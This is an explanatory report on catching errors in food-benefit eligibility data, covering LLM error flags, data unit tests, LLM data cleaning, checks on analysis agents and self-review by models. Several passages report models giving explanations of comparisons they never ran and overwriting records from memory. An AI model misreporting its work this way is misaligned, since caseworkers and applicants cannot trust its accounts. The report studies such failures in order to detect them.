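US states are now deciding how to combine such checks for food benefits. Blake reports that payment errors, counting both overpayments and underpayments, amounted to 10.62 percent of benefits nationally in the 2025 fiscal year. From October 2027, a 2025 law requires states with error rates of 6 percent or more to pay for part of the benefits.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used federally published records of state audits to simulate a second review before payment. The error rate started at or above 6 percent in 26 states and Washington, D.C.

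| Approach | What the reviewer checks | Jurisdictions that fall below 6% |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags only | Specific discrepancies that a language model points out | 19 of 27 |
| Risk scores only | Selected parts of the cases that a statistical model ranks as riskiest | 25 of 27 |
| Combined | All flags, riskiest cases first, then cases without flags | 26 of 27 |

Where both risk scores alone and the combined approach reached the target, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time. Reviewers who have only a score must search for an error that may not exist, while a flag shows them where to look. But a language model that reads the case file cannot find income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, AI flags alone did not find enough errors for the state to reach the target.

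Chohlas-Wood simulated the AI checks without running a language model. He took the errors that state auditors had found, assumed which kinds AI could detect, and flagged each of those with a probability of 80 percent. The number of jurisdictions fell from 19 to 14 under narrower assumptions about what AI can detect and rose to 27 under broader ones. The combined approach remained cheaper than risk scores alone in most jurisdictions under every assumption tested.

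The simulation set the share of flags that are real at 80 percent and did not vary it separately. In the agency's example above, the share is 20 percent, so staff would check four times as many flags for each real error. When Chohlas-Wood merely doubled the time per flag, the cost advantage fell from about 7 times to 4.2. False flags also do harm in the combined approach, because a flagged case gets no other review. The simulation also assumes that reviewers confirm each flagged error with the same probability, independently of the others, so it leaves out the shared blind spots that raised escaped errors from 40 to 64.

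Like the official error rate, the simulation leaves out wrongful denials such as Marta's, because the auditors sampled only households that were receiving benefits.

A state that adopts the combined approach may not know for some time whether it works. U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?* notes that the official error rate comes from a small sample and usually arrives two to three months late. Chohlas-Wood recommends first comparing AI flags with human assessments of real case files, then running pilots to measure how quickly and accurately reviewers resolve the flags.

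## Experiments on catching errors in data and data cleaning

Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80 percent of the errors it can detect. Several experiments from 2026 measured such rates by planting errors in incoming data, and others compared data cleaned by language models with a correct version.

### How a data unit test works

To build a data unit test, an engineer starts by profiling a sample of data known to be good. For each column, the profile gives the type of value, the lowest and highest values, the share of blanks and the number of different values. Each of these suggests a rule. Together the rules form the test, which rejects any new batch that breaks even one of them. In the process described in *Will This Data Break My Task?* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026), a batch that passes goes on to the next program, while one that fails goes into quarantine and engineers receive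 an alert so that they can fix the data.

At Marta's agency, the sample could be a month of applications that staff have checked by hand. It might yield these five rules:

| Kind of rule | Rule for each monthly batch | Error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Monthly income is a number | "16OO", with letters in place of zeros |
| Range | Monthly income is between $0 and $10,000 | $160,000, because the software lost a decimal point |
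| Missing values | No birth date is blank | A form whose second page failed to scan |
| Uniqueness | No application number appears twice | A file that someone loaded twice |
| Distribution | Median income is within 10 percent of last month's | Every pay slip read as weekly |

Marta's false income of $6,933 passes all five rules. It is a number below $10,000, and her birth date and application number are valid. If the tool misreads the pay period on 200 of 10,000 slips, the median moves by at most two percentiles, too little to break the last rule.

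A sixth rule, "no blank pay periods", would catch the error only if it ran before the tool filled in its default. Afterwards every row has a pay period, and Marta's is "weekly". *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of placeholder a disguised missing value. Its example is a birth date of 01.01.1900, which has the right format but means the date is unknown. The agency should therefore test the data before and after every step that changes it, and the tool should write "unknown" instead of guessing.

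### Rules that are too strict or too loose

Engineers often write rules for checking data one column at a time, which takes too long for a table with hundreds of columns. Google and Amazon developed tools that suggest rules from past data. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV) summarizes earlier batches in a schema and alerts users when a new batch departs from it. The user then has to decide whether to fix the data or update the schema, as *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) explains. Amazon's Deequ also lets engineers state a rule in a single line, such as "at least 99 percent of approved households have a postal address".

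Rules suggested from a sample of data can be too strict or too loose. If last month's applicants came from 40 counties, a rule that allows only those 40 will reject the first applicant from another one, while a rule that accepts any text will let "Unknown" through as a county. *Auto-Validate* (2021) tested TFDV and Deequ on production data with their suggested rules unedited. TFDV raised false alarms on more than 90 percent of text columns and Deequ on more than 20 percent. The companies that made the tools expect an engineer to approve the rules first, so these figures show what happens when an organization skips that step.

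*Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) notes that frequent false alarms quickly erode users' confidence. Loose rules are also a problem in live use. According to *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), most machine-learning pipelines already have some schema checks but still suffer many data errors.

### Tests derived from the program that uses the data

A sample of past data does not show what the programs that use the data need. Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026) illustrate this in *PrismaDV* with an invented travel company that uses Deequ's suggested rules. One night, a program that emails discounts to customers crashes because a completed booking has no email address. No rule checked booking status and email address together. The next night, the rules reject a batch over the country code "GER" and a rare guest category, both of which the company's programs can handle. The engineers release the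 batch, and another program fails because it divides by the spread of the revenue figures, which is zero in that batch.

Their system, PrismaDV, examines the program as well as the data:

1. Ordinary software profiles a good sample.
2. A language model lists the columns that the program uses, alone or together.
3. The model finds the lines of code that handle each column and writes down in plain language what they take for granted, such as "every completed booking has an email address".
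4. It turns each assumption into an executable rule.
5. Ordinary software discards rules that do not run or that fail on the good sample.

Each rule stays linked to the assumption and the lines of code behind it, so an engineer can correct a wrong assumption and regenerate the rule. In Marta's case, the model might infer that the amount must be weekly because the code multiplies it by 52 and divides by 12. A profile of past incomes would not reveal this. The rule would still have to use the pay period printed on the slip, because the default would otherwise pass.

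Chen and colleagues tested the system on five datasets, with 60 small programs in total and 25 deliberately damaged batches per dataset. A language model wrote the programs, including lines that check each program's assumptions, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They removed those lines before showing the code to any system, then used them to determine which programs each batch harmed. Of the 1,500 pairs of program and batch, 673 were harmful and 827 harmless.

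| Source of the rules | Harmful batches rejected (of 673) | Harmless batches rejected (of 827) |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 560 (83%) | 693 (84%) |
| TFDV | 456 (68%) | 475 (57%) |
| GPT-5, prompted with two examples | 614 (91%) | 636 (77%) |
| General coding agent with GPT-5 | 622 (92%) | 648 (78%) |
| PrismaDV with GPT-4.1 | 551 (82%) | 343 (41%) |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 368 (55%) | 112 (14%) |

Deequ's rules rejected harmful and harmless batches at almost the same rate, so a rejection was little help in predicting whether the program would fail. PrismaDV with GPT-4.1 caught about as many harmful batches as Deequ, with half the false alarms.

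The version with GPT-5 has the best published score, an F1 of 77.4 percent. F1 is high only if a system finds most of what it is looking for and is usually right when it reports a find. The researchers counted harmless batches as the thing to find, so the published recall of 86.6 percent is the share of harmless batches that the system let through. The same version missed 305 of the 673 harmful batches. An agency that worries more about wrong denials than about delays would do better with GPT-4.1, despite its lower score.

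Every batch in this test was damaged, but in the harmless ones the damage did not affect the program using the data. Many of Deequ's false alarms therefore pointed to real errors. A wrong house number, for example, does not change Marta's eligibility score, but it sends her letter to a neighbor. The agency needs a separate test for each program that uses the data. It should also not expect these false-alarm rates in an ordinary month, when most data are undamaged. All the models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

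PrismaDV's advantage may also come less from its analysis of code than its design suggests. Removing the search for relevant lines, the written assumptions or the rules that span several columns lowered F1 by less than one percentage point in each case. Simpler prompts often produced the right rule too, but they also produced rules that did not hold on the data. Discarding every rule that fails on known good data takes little effort and probably helps however the rules are generated.

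A smaller test checked single assumptions in 63 pieces of code, each paired with one acceptable and one unacceptable dataset. PrismaDV with GPT-5 rejected 48 of the 63 unacceptable datasets and raised 2 false alarms, while Deequ rejected 27 and raised 19 false alarms. A method that looked only for statistically unusual data rejected all 126 datasets, including the acceptable ones.

### Sixteen planted anomalies

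Language models can also write rules from the data alone. In *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance*, Gargouri and Reza (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the column names and sample rows from tables of English football matches. They then planted 16 anomalies and compared three sets of rules.

| Planted anomalies | Basic manual rules | Expanded manual rules | Basic rules plus the model's |
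|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or duplicate identifiers | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or invalid values, such as an impossible match status | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mixed errors that spread to other tables | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Total | 7 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The basic rules covered structure but barely tested whether values made sense, so they missed every anomaly in the middle row. The model's rules closed this gap as well as a person's did, so the model can save work. Some work remains, because of the 25 tests the model wrote, only 9 were useful, while 4 repeated existing rules and 12 ran without adding anything.

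Finding all 16 anomalies is weak evidence about the detection rate. A check that catches only 83 percent of errors would still have a 5 percent chance of finding all 16 in a random sample of real errors. These anomalies were not a random sample, because the researchers chose them, and no table had more than 100 rows. Ten repetitions, five of them with newly written tests, gave the same totals. The model's rules were therefore consistent, but every repetition used the same 16 anomalies. The comparison also counted only detections, so a set of rules that raised many false alarms would have scored just as well.

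### Turning an escaped error into a rule

Organizations usually add data-checking rules after something has gone wrong. Glock and colleagues automated this with a system called LeDQER, which gives a language model a faulty record that passed the existing rules and has it propose new ones. The system keeps a rule only if it runs and catches the error that prompted it. It then uses separate test data to remove rules that overlap or raise too many false alarms.

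The rules caught the original error with an average F1 of 0.66 when tested with three small models that can run on an organization's own computers. They worked best on surplus text in a field, such as a postal code with the district's name attached (0.87), and worst on contradictions between columns, such as a postal code that doesn't match the city (0.4). Marta's error is this kind of contradiction, between $1,600 on the slip and $6,933 in the file. Telling the model which column was wrong and the type of error raised F1 by 0.33 on average, so a useful rule is more likely if the clerk who reports a problem also describes it.

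The test also shows that a ban on false alarms can leave many faulty rows undetected. Under such a ban, the final rules found at least half of the faulty rows in four of the five datasets. The exception was a table of tax records, where accepting six false alarms raised the share found by about 70 percentage points, to more than 99 percent. In a table of flights, doing the same raised the share far less. The agency has to find out how much accepting a few false alarms would help with its own data.

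### When a language model does the cleaning

After cleaning software finds an error, it still has to choose a replacement value, and a wrong replacement can be harder to notice than the original error. For example, Marta's blank pay period was visible until the tool filled it in.

In *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, Fadlallah (2026) planted 30 to 33 errors in each of three datasets, on credit, patients and radiation, along with five unusual but valid values. An ordinary program with profiling and fixed checks found 48 percent of the errors, and 69 percent of its reports were right. The best setup with a language model found 30 percent of the errors, and 89 percent of its reports were right. When the model had only a description of the data and up to ten rows, it found less than 1 percent of the errors. Adding the profile to its prompt raised this to 20 percent.

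Fadlallah used a small model, gpt-oss-20b, and a stronger one would probably find more errors. But an ordinary check takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to run it first and give the model the results. Repair went much worse than detection. The best set-up proposed the known correct value in under 3 percent of the cases it tried to repair, and the others never did.

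*Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a study from University College London, shows how such mistakes affect a result. It used a survey that has followed a group of young people in England from age 14 to 32. Experienced researchers had already cleaned the data, and a colleague had reviewed their code. The study gave eight language models the raw files and detailed instructions for 20 tasks that would produce 102 variables, such as sex, ethnicity and income. It then compared the models' output with the researchers' version cell by cell.

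The best model, Gemma 4 31B, got 86 percent of the variables right. The weakest model with usable output, Ministral 3 14B, created 95 percent of the variables but got only 53 percent right. Its scripts ran without warnings, and the columns looked normal. In the income variable, it had changed the code for some missing answers from −1 to 1, so people who had not reported an income appeared to have a low one.

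| Difference between groups | Researchers' data | Gemma 4 31B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: White and Black African | £54 | £54 | £165 |
| Income: in paid work at 19 and others | −£39 | −£39 | £11 |
| Income: male and female | £46 | £46 | £38 |
| Body mass index: male and female | −0.68 | −0.68 | −0.66 |

The ethnic difference in income was too uncertain to distinguish from zero in the researchers' data but looked large and clear in Ministral's version. The difference by work at 19 was clear in the researchers' data, but in Ministral's version it changed sign and became indistinguishable from zero. Results for body mass index hardly changed, so an analyst who checked only those would have concluded that the cleaning had worked.

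The best model's 86 percent is also less reassuring for decisions about individuals than it seems, because Nixon and colleagues counted a categorical variable as correct if at least 95 percent of its cells matched. At Marta's agency, that standard would allow errors in 500 of 10,000 applications. All the models did much worse when every cell had to match.

Some mismatches reflected defensible choices. For example, Gemma took its ethnic categories from earlier rounds of the survey, while the researchers had used later ones. Missing values were a bigger problem. With them left out of the comparison, 94 percent of the variables the best model produced were correct, up from 86 percent, so an agency should check missing values first. Household income, which matters most to a benefit agency, was among the hardest tasks, and the models completed it in fewer than 30 percent of runs. People make coding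 errors too. Nixon and colleagues cite a study that found them in a quarter of the economics and political science papers it examined.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?*, a survey of the field, that even advanced cleaning agents still produce made-up output. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Ensembling LLM-Induced Decision Trees for Explainable and Robust Error Detection* that a model given the same prompt twice can label the same cell as an error the first time and as correct the next.

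One remedy is to have the model write a cleaning program that people can inspect and that runs without the model. In *TabClean* (2026), each proposed repair must also include a statement of the evidence it requires, and a missing value can be filled in only from a definite source. The weekly default would fail that requirement because nothing on Marta's slip supports it.

### Cleaning from the data or from memory

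Researchers often test cleaning systems on public tables of films, hospitals or beers. A language model may have learned the right values for these tables in training, but that wouldn't help it correct records about Marta, who isn't in any model's training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, measured the effect of this prior knowledge by replacing the names in such tables with invented ones and leaving the errors in place.

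In 190 rows of the film table, the year column contained three consecutive years, such as "2014 2015 2016", instead of one. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the right year in 173 of these rows when they had real film titles, but in only 35 when the titles were made up of other English words and the years were unchanged. With the altered titles, it mostly chose the first year. A line of code that always took the middle year would have been right in 167 rows with either set of titles. The instructions did not specify which year to choose, so the model's success with the real titles must have depended heavily on their familiarity.

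Renaming hurt repair more than detection. In the hospital table, DeepSeek still found most of the damaged names and addresses when they consisted of meaningless syllables, but it rarely restored them correctly. Renaming had removed some of the information needed for repair, since an invented hospital's phone number can't be worked out from its name. Systems that could use the whole table did well with both real and invented hospitals, because other rows about the same hospital contained the missing values. This gives the agency a reason to provide cleaning software with a household's earlier records, where the law allows it, and to test the software on invented applicants.

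A model can also change data it should preserve because the data contradict a familiar fact. The researchers deliberately assigned films to the wrong directors, such as *Taken* to Stanley Kubrick, and treated those entries as values to preserve. Under ordinary instructions, four commercial models replaced 68 to 100 percent of them with the real director. When the instructions gave the table priority over outside knowledge, GPT-6.1-Sol replaced none of 57, while Qwen3.8-Max still replaced 23. The models changed the cities of hospitals and breweries much less often. Such corrections would be welcome in a film guide, but an agency needs to know when its records disagree with the outside world, and a model that overwrites an entry hides the disagreement.

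Yang and colleagues also found errors in the supposedly correct tables. In a table of medical articles, the "correct" version had changed dates such as 1/1/13 to 1/13/01, probably through a spreadsheet. Of the 461 repairs credited to one cleaning system, 434 reproduced this error. A model that corrected a journal's identification number to match the medical database PubMed received no credit. An agency that tests its software against old files cleaned by staff can also count errors as correct repairs, so it should check some of the "correct" values against original documents.

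### Finding errors that cleaning introduces

An agency can find cleaning errors only if it keeps the raw data and their lineage. Fadlallah had the software write its repairs as scripts that preserve the original values, so anyone can undo the repairs. An agency with both the raw and cleaned data can look for errors in several ways, but each method misses different ones.

The agency counts the same things before and after each cleaning step and asks for an explanation of every change. These invented figures show why counting only the rows is not enough.

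| Count | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People in the households | 26,400 | 26,290 |
| Pairs with the same surname, address and birth date | 110 | 0 |
| Blank pay periods | 200 | 0 |

No application has disappeared, but the 10,000 households no longer include any twins, which is hardly believable. The 200 blanks are also gone, although no one asked an employer. The same kind of count would have revealed Ministral's mistake, because the number of missing incomes fell while the number in the lowest income group rose.

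**Reconciliation with totals** compares the tool's total with a figure from another source. Suppose the wage register shows that the 10,000 applicants earn a total of $19 million a month. If the tool reads 200 monthly slips of $1,600 as weekly, its total will be about $1.07 million, or 5.6 percent, too high. Errors can cancel out in a total, and Robodebt's averaging left the annual total unchanged, so the agency should also compare totals for smaller groups, such as the employees of one firm.

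Totals are also useful for checking copied data. Gargouri and Reza moved three tables to another database and compared row counts, blanks and checksums (fingerprints of the contents), all of which matched. But they had planted no errors in the copies, so the test shows that the comparison runs but not how many errors it would catch.

**Planted errors.** Staff insert known errors into a copy of the data, run the cleaning and count how many errors it corrects, misses or makes worse. If it corrects all 59 errors of one kind, the agency can be 95 percent confident that it corrects more than 95 percent of that kind. The copy should also contain unusual cases that are correct, as in Fadlallah's experiment, because good cleaning leaves those alone. Examples include twins and people paid monthly. The result covers only the kinds of errors that staff planted.

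In double cleaning, two people clean the same sample of cases from the original documents without seeing each other's work, and software compares the results cell by cell. The tool can take the place of one of them. Suppose one person finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. Together they have found 46. The first person found 24 of the second person's 30, which suggests a detection rate of 80 percent if the two miss errors independently. The 40 errors would then be 80 percent of a total of 50, which leaves about four that neither found. If both tend to overlook the same things, more remain. This is the most expensive method, but the cell-by-cell comparison in the London study found errors that had produced no warning.

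**Rerunning the result on uncleaned data.** The agency calculates each recommendation twice, with and without the cleaning, and sends the cases that change to a caseworker. Suppose a mother of twins earns $2,500 a month, and the income limit is $2,800 for a household of three and $2,200 for two. She qualifies on the raw data, but not after the tool deletes one twin as a duplicate. A caseworker can resolve this by checking the two birth certificates. If the raw data are too messy for the tool to run, the agency can undo one cleaning step at a time, which also shows which step changed the result. A rerun cannot reveal an error in both versions of the data, and it does not test the analysis itself.

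## Experiments on catching errors in a model's analysis

An analysis can be wrong even when the data is clean. Suppose the director of Marta's agency asks an AI agent which five counties deny the most applications and how that list compares with last year's. The agent has to find the right files, decide what counts as a denial, write the code and describe the result. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a table that looks right but has wrong numbers, and the director will never see the code. To catch such mistakes, researchers have tested fixed rules that run while the agent works and language models that review finished work, including their own.

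### Checking each operation before it runs

RADAR, which Yan and colleagues published in September 2026, relies on fixed rules. They first examined DS-STAR, an earlier agent that already uses a language model to verify its plans and results. On three collections of data-analysis tasks, 580 of DS-STAR's runs scored zero, and 405 of those were silent errors.

RADAR handles a question in five steps:

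1. Before any question arrives, software records what each file contains, where in the file it is, and whether the software read all of it or only a part.
2. A language model breaks the question into the pieces of information it requires, and RADAR retrieves matching files and passages along with their locations.
3. The agent submits each step of its analysis as one of eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a database query. For each query, it must name the input tables.
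4. Before running a query, RADAR compares it with what it has recorded about those tables. If they conflict, it rejects the query and returns the reason, the evidence and hints for a correction.
5. RADAR records the result of every operation, so that later checks can use it.

One of the tasks was to place two top-five rankings side by side, much as the director wants. Another agent merged the two tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the database paired every row of one table with every row of the other, giving 5 × 5 = 25 rows. The code ran, and the table looked well formed. RADAR had recorded that both tables had several rows, and it found no pairing condition in the query, so it rejected the merge. The agent then paired the entries by rank. An agent that needs all 25 combinations can specify that explicitly.

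Another rule covers filters. Suppose a column of countries contains only "USA" and "Canada", and the agent requests rows where the country is "United States". The query would find no rows, so a count based on it would be zero. RADAR rejects the query and returns the two values that exist. It does this only if it has a complete list of the column's values, which it confirms by comparing the list's length with the number of different values in the column. If the agent has only a preview, "United States" might appear further down, so RADAR lets the query run.

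When a result is suspicious but not clearly wrong, RADAR leaves the decision to the agent. For example, an empty table may be correct, so RADAR delivers it with details of the values and keys involved. In another example, a merge silently dropped a whole year of data, much as the merge at Marta's agency dropped 300 applications. The agent's inspection of the data revealed the missing year, and RADAR's record of that inspection guided the repair. This method depends on the agent inspecting the right column, which isn't necessary when simply counting what goes into the merge and what comes out.

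### Why errors of scope remain

Yan and colleagues ran both systems on 1,054 tasks with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also ran RADAR with parts of it switched off.

| System | Silent errors in 1,054 tasks |
|---|---|
| DS-STAR | 405 |
| RADAR without its first look at the files' contents | 409 |
| RADAR without checks, feedback and automatic repair | 377 |
| Complete RADAR | 289 |

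The 28.6 percent drop from 405 to 289 can't all be attributed to the rules, because the two systems also differ in other ways. Switching off the checks and their feedback added 88 silent errors. A rule can compare a query only with information the system already has about the data, and switching off the first look at the files added 120 silent errors even though the checks were still running.

Even with its checks, RADAR cost less than DS-STAR, at $1.16 versus $3.47 in total for the 104 tasks in one collection. It also failed to deliver a result less often, in 24 of the 1,054 tasks compared with 84 for DS-STAR, so it did not reduce silent errors by leaving more tasks unanswered.

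The rules worked best on mistakes in combining and reshaping tables. The share of delivered results with such an error fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent. Errors of scope, such as selecting the wrong records, fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 percent and remained the most frequent kind. Yan and colleagues give no explicit reason, but it may be that RADAR's rules look for conflicts between a query and the data, and a query with the wrong scope may not contain one. For example, if the director's agent counts every application with the status "closed" as a denial, it will include people who withdrew. This query fits the table and conflicts only with what the director meant by a denial, which RADAR leaves to the agent to interpret.

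With every check switched on, RADAR still made a silent error in 27 percent of the tasks. The tasks were hard, and the model was cheap. Human experts scored 0.768 on average on the collection of 104 tasks, compared with 0.723 for RADAR.

### Right answers from wrong calculations

Suppose the director asks how many applications the agency denied in March, and the agent writes a query that doesn't exclude withdrawn applications. If nobody withdrew in March, the number is right, and a test that checks only the answer will count it as a success. But when three people withdraw in April, the same query gives the wrong number for that month.

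Dutta and Moharir propose to catch this with an "execution contract". Before the agent sees any results, it writes down in a fixed format which tables, links, filters, groups and formulas the question requires. A program then compares the contract with the query, and the query with the final answer. The order matters because a model that has already seen the result can produce a plausible account of a plan it never made. Dutta and Moharir did not test the effect of this order separately.

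In an August 2026 experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote queries for the same 100 database questions under three kinds of instructions. It wrote the query at once, wrote a short summary of the planned steps first, or wrote a contract first. A program compared each query with a reference query.

| Instructions | Correct answers | Correct answers whose query failed the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 11 (55%) |
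| Summary first | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Contract first | 24 | 11 (46%) |

These numbers are too small to show that contracts help. With 24 correct answers, the true share for contracts could be from about 26 to 67 percent. The program also marked some valid queries as failures because it could not show that they were equivalent to the reference, so an unknown number of the 35 failures are false alarms.

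Errors in the other direction were common too. Of the 122 queries that passed the comparison across the three conditions, 91 gave an answer that did not match the reference. Dutta and Moharir say possible reasons include ambiguous questions and debatable reference answers. An agency therefore cannot assume that a query is correct because it passes.

One of their checks doesn't require a reference query, which makes it more practical for an agency. When the model wrote a summary first, 83 of its queries ran, but only 67 agreed with both the summary and the final answer. Marta's caseworker read an explanation that described a comparison that was never run. A program can detect this error by comparing the explanation with the list of executed steps, without determining whether Marta qualifies.

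### Information from after the decision

The model that scored Marta relied on whether a household held a benefit card, which the agency issues only after approval. None of these checks would catch this leakage, because the column exists and the software reads it correctly.

The agency can test for leakage by rerunning old cases with only the information that was available at the time. In this invented example, it takes 1,000 closed cases that the developers kept out of training. Staff have already established by hand who qualified. The agency restores every field to its value on the day before the decision, then scores each case twice.

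| Cases | Wrong with today's files | Wrong with restored files |
|---|---|---|
| 600 renewals | 6 | 6 |
| 400 first-time applicants | 4 | 44 |
| Total | 10 | 50 |

The model appears to be 99 percent accurate with today's files, but with the restored files it is 95 percent accurate overall and only 89 percent accurate for first-time applicants, who have no card before the decision. To find the cause, engineers restore one column at a time. If restoring the card column alone raises errors from 10 to 50, they remove that column, retrain the model and repeat the test.

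This works only if the lineage shows when each value entered the file. If it does, the agency can also add a permanent data unit test that rejects any training value recorded after the decision. If the agency has overwritten its old values, it can instead have the model score new applications, keep the scores hidden from staff, and compare them with the outcomes of careful manual reviews. That takes months, but the scores cannot contain information recorded after the decision.

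Leakage can also occur when the same household appears in both the training and test data. If a family applied in 2024 and again in 2025, the model's test score may partly reflect patterns specific to that family rather than how well it assesses applications. The developers should keep all of a household's applications in either the training set or the test set, and they should test on a later period than they trained on.

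### Code that runs with the wrong statistical method

An agent can also choose a method that does not suit the data. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 425 tasks based on published analyses and course material in economics, biology and medicine. Each agent received a question and a dataset, but no method. It had to report a p-value (the chance of seeing a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect) and say whether the evidence was significant.

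GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion in 92.9 percent of attempts at the easier tasks but in only 58.3 percent at the hard ones, where guessing between the two possible conclusions would be right about 50 percent of the time. Its p-value was also close to the reference in only 30.5 percent of attempts at the hard tasks. In one example about tumors, GPT-5.4 wrote that a few extreme values could distort the result, but then used linear regression and reported a strong association. A method based on ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, showed no significant association. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may choose methods better.

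Running an analysis several times and comparing the results can reveal unstable results, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Miao and colleagues ran each task three times, and GPT-5.4 failed to reach the right conclusion in any run on 32 percent of the hard tasks. Because only two conclusions were possible, the three runs on those tasks would usually have agreed on the wrong one.

### A model reviewing its own work

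The easiest way to review an analysis is to ask the model that produced it to check it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) investigated why this so often fails. Tsui placed the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and kept everything else the same. In one example, the wrong statement was that 1 + 1 = 3. The model corrected the statement when it was in the user's message, but not when it was in the model's own reply.

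Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (share of cases put right when the error is the model's own ÷ share put right when it is the user's)

A model that recovers from 80 percent of the user's errors and 28 percent of its own has a blind spot of 65 percent, because 28 is 65 percent lower than 80. The average blind spot of 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent.

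Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely include a correction partway through an answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, which shows that the models were already able to correct themselves. This suggests that the agency could take the simple precaution of pasting the analysis into a new session and presenting it as someone else's work.

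The precaution helps much less with real mistakes. Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and placed them in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They probably lacked the knowledge to recognize many of the others, wherever those appeared. Almost any model can detect that 1 + 1 = 3 is wrong, so testing with such an easy planted error makes self-review look far more useful than it is.

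Results also differ greatly between models. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) asked three older models whether their own wrong answers to school math problems were correct. Claude 3 Haiku detected 10 percent of its errors, DeepSeek-Chat 57 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo 82 percent. But Li asked only about wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100 percent. Detecting an error was also not enough to fix it. When asked to verify and correct its solutions, GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed only 27 percent of its errors.

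### Does a different model help?

A reviewing model from another company may have different weaknesses. Song (October 2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean, ten each of program code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each text, 150 in all. Opus, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the texts in new sessions. A program counted a planted error as found if a reviewer's comment matched the error's location, wording and type closely enough.

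| Two reviews | Planted errors matched |
|---|---|
| Opus twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Opus and GPT-5.4, same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair clearly beat two reviews by Opus, but it matched only six more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, a difference that could be due to chance. A single review by GPT-5.4 matched 64 errors, as many as two by Opus. The mixed pair may therefore have done well because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer, rather than because its misses are independent of Opus's. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would also need texts written by GPT-5.4, so that each model reviewed both its own work and the other's.

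The mixed pair's misses were still linked. In the runs behind that pair's result, Opus matched 56 errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 24 errors in common and matched about 96 in total. They had 35 in common and matched 85 in total, which is the positive covariance described in the theory of layered checks. Another company's model doesn't help if it is weak. The smaller Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 20 percent of the errors per review with the original request, while Opus found 27 percent without it.

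The exact percentages are uncertain. Song had three runs of each kind of review, and the published comparison uses one of the best pairings. Over all pairings, mixed pairs matched 44.7 to 56.7 percent and Opus pairs matched 30.0 to 42.7 percent, so even the worst mixed pair did slightly better than the best Opus pair. But the matching program may have favored GPT-5.4, because it compared comments with error descriptions in Korean, and 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main run were in English.

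More important for an agency, both models missed the same 65 of the 150 errors. They were better at spotting wrong facts than missing context, such as a program's failure to allow for a pay slip without a pay period. Opus found 48 percent of the wrong facts and 13 percent of the errors involving missing context. GPT-5.4, when it also had the original request, found 58 and 26 percent. On average, less than a third of each model's comments matched a planted error, although some of the others may have pointed to real flaws.

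### Five models and 24 known defects

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, tested reviewers on defects people had introduced by accident. Their system, BenchGuard, audits the tasks researchers use to test AI agents. Each task has instructions, a reference solution, a scoring program and a computing environment, which should all agree. In one task, the instructions named a data file recorded at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution read one recorded at 100 hertz, so an agent that followed the instructions could be marked wrong.

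BenchGuard gives a language model all four parts and prompts it to look for contradictions in a fixed order. Tu and colleagues ran it with five models on 50 bioinformatics tasks. Experts had already revised 17 of those tasks without using BenchGuard, correcting 24 separate defects. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the exact cause of 13 defects. At least one of the five models identified the exact cause of 20, and including partial matches raises the total to 23. The whole audit took less than 12 minutes and cost $14.38.

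This comparison is between five reviews and one, so, as in Song's experiment, some of the gain may come from extra attempts rather than the variety of models. The five reviews also produced 383 findings to read, including duplicates, but Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort the 272 that did not match an expert revision. Most of these were minor or debatable, but 24 looked like real contradictions, which stemmed from five distinct problems.

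All five models also flagged a step the experts had not marked, in which one reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. Tu and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the solution knew a good reason for the removal but never wrote it down. People who know a system well may fill such gaps in the instructions without noticing them.

Marta's agency also has documents that should agree: the eligibility rules, the program and the text of the denial letter. The rules refer to monthly income, but the program multiplies income by 52 without requiring a pay period. A model that reads both could flag the contradiction before the tool processes any applications.

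### Whether models report their own failures

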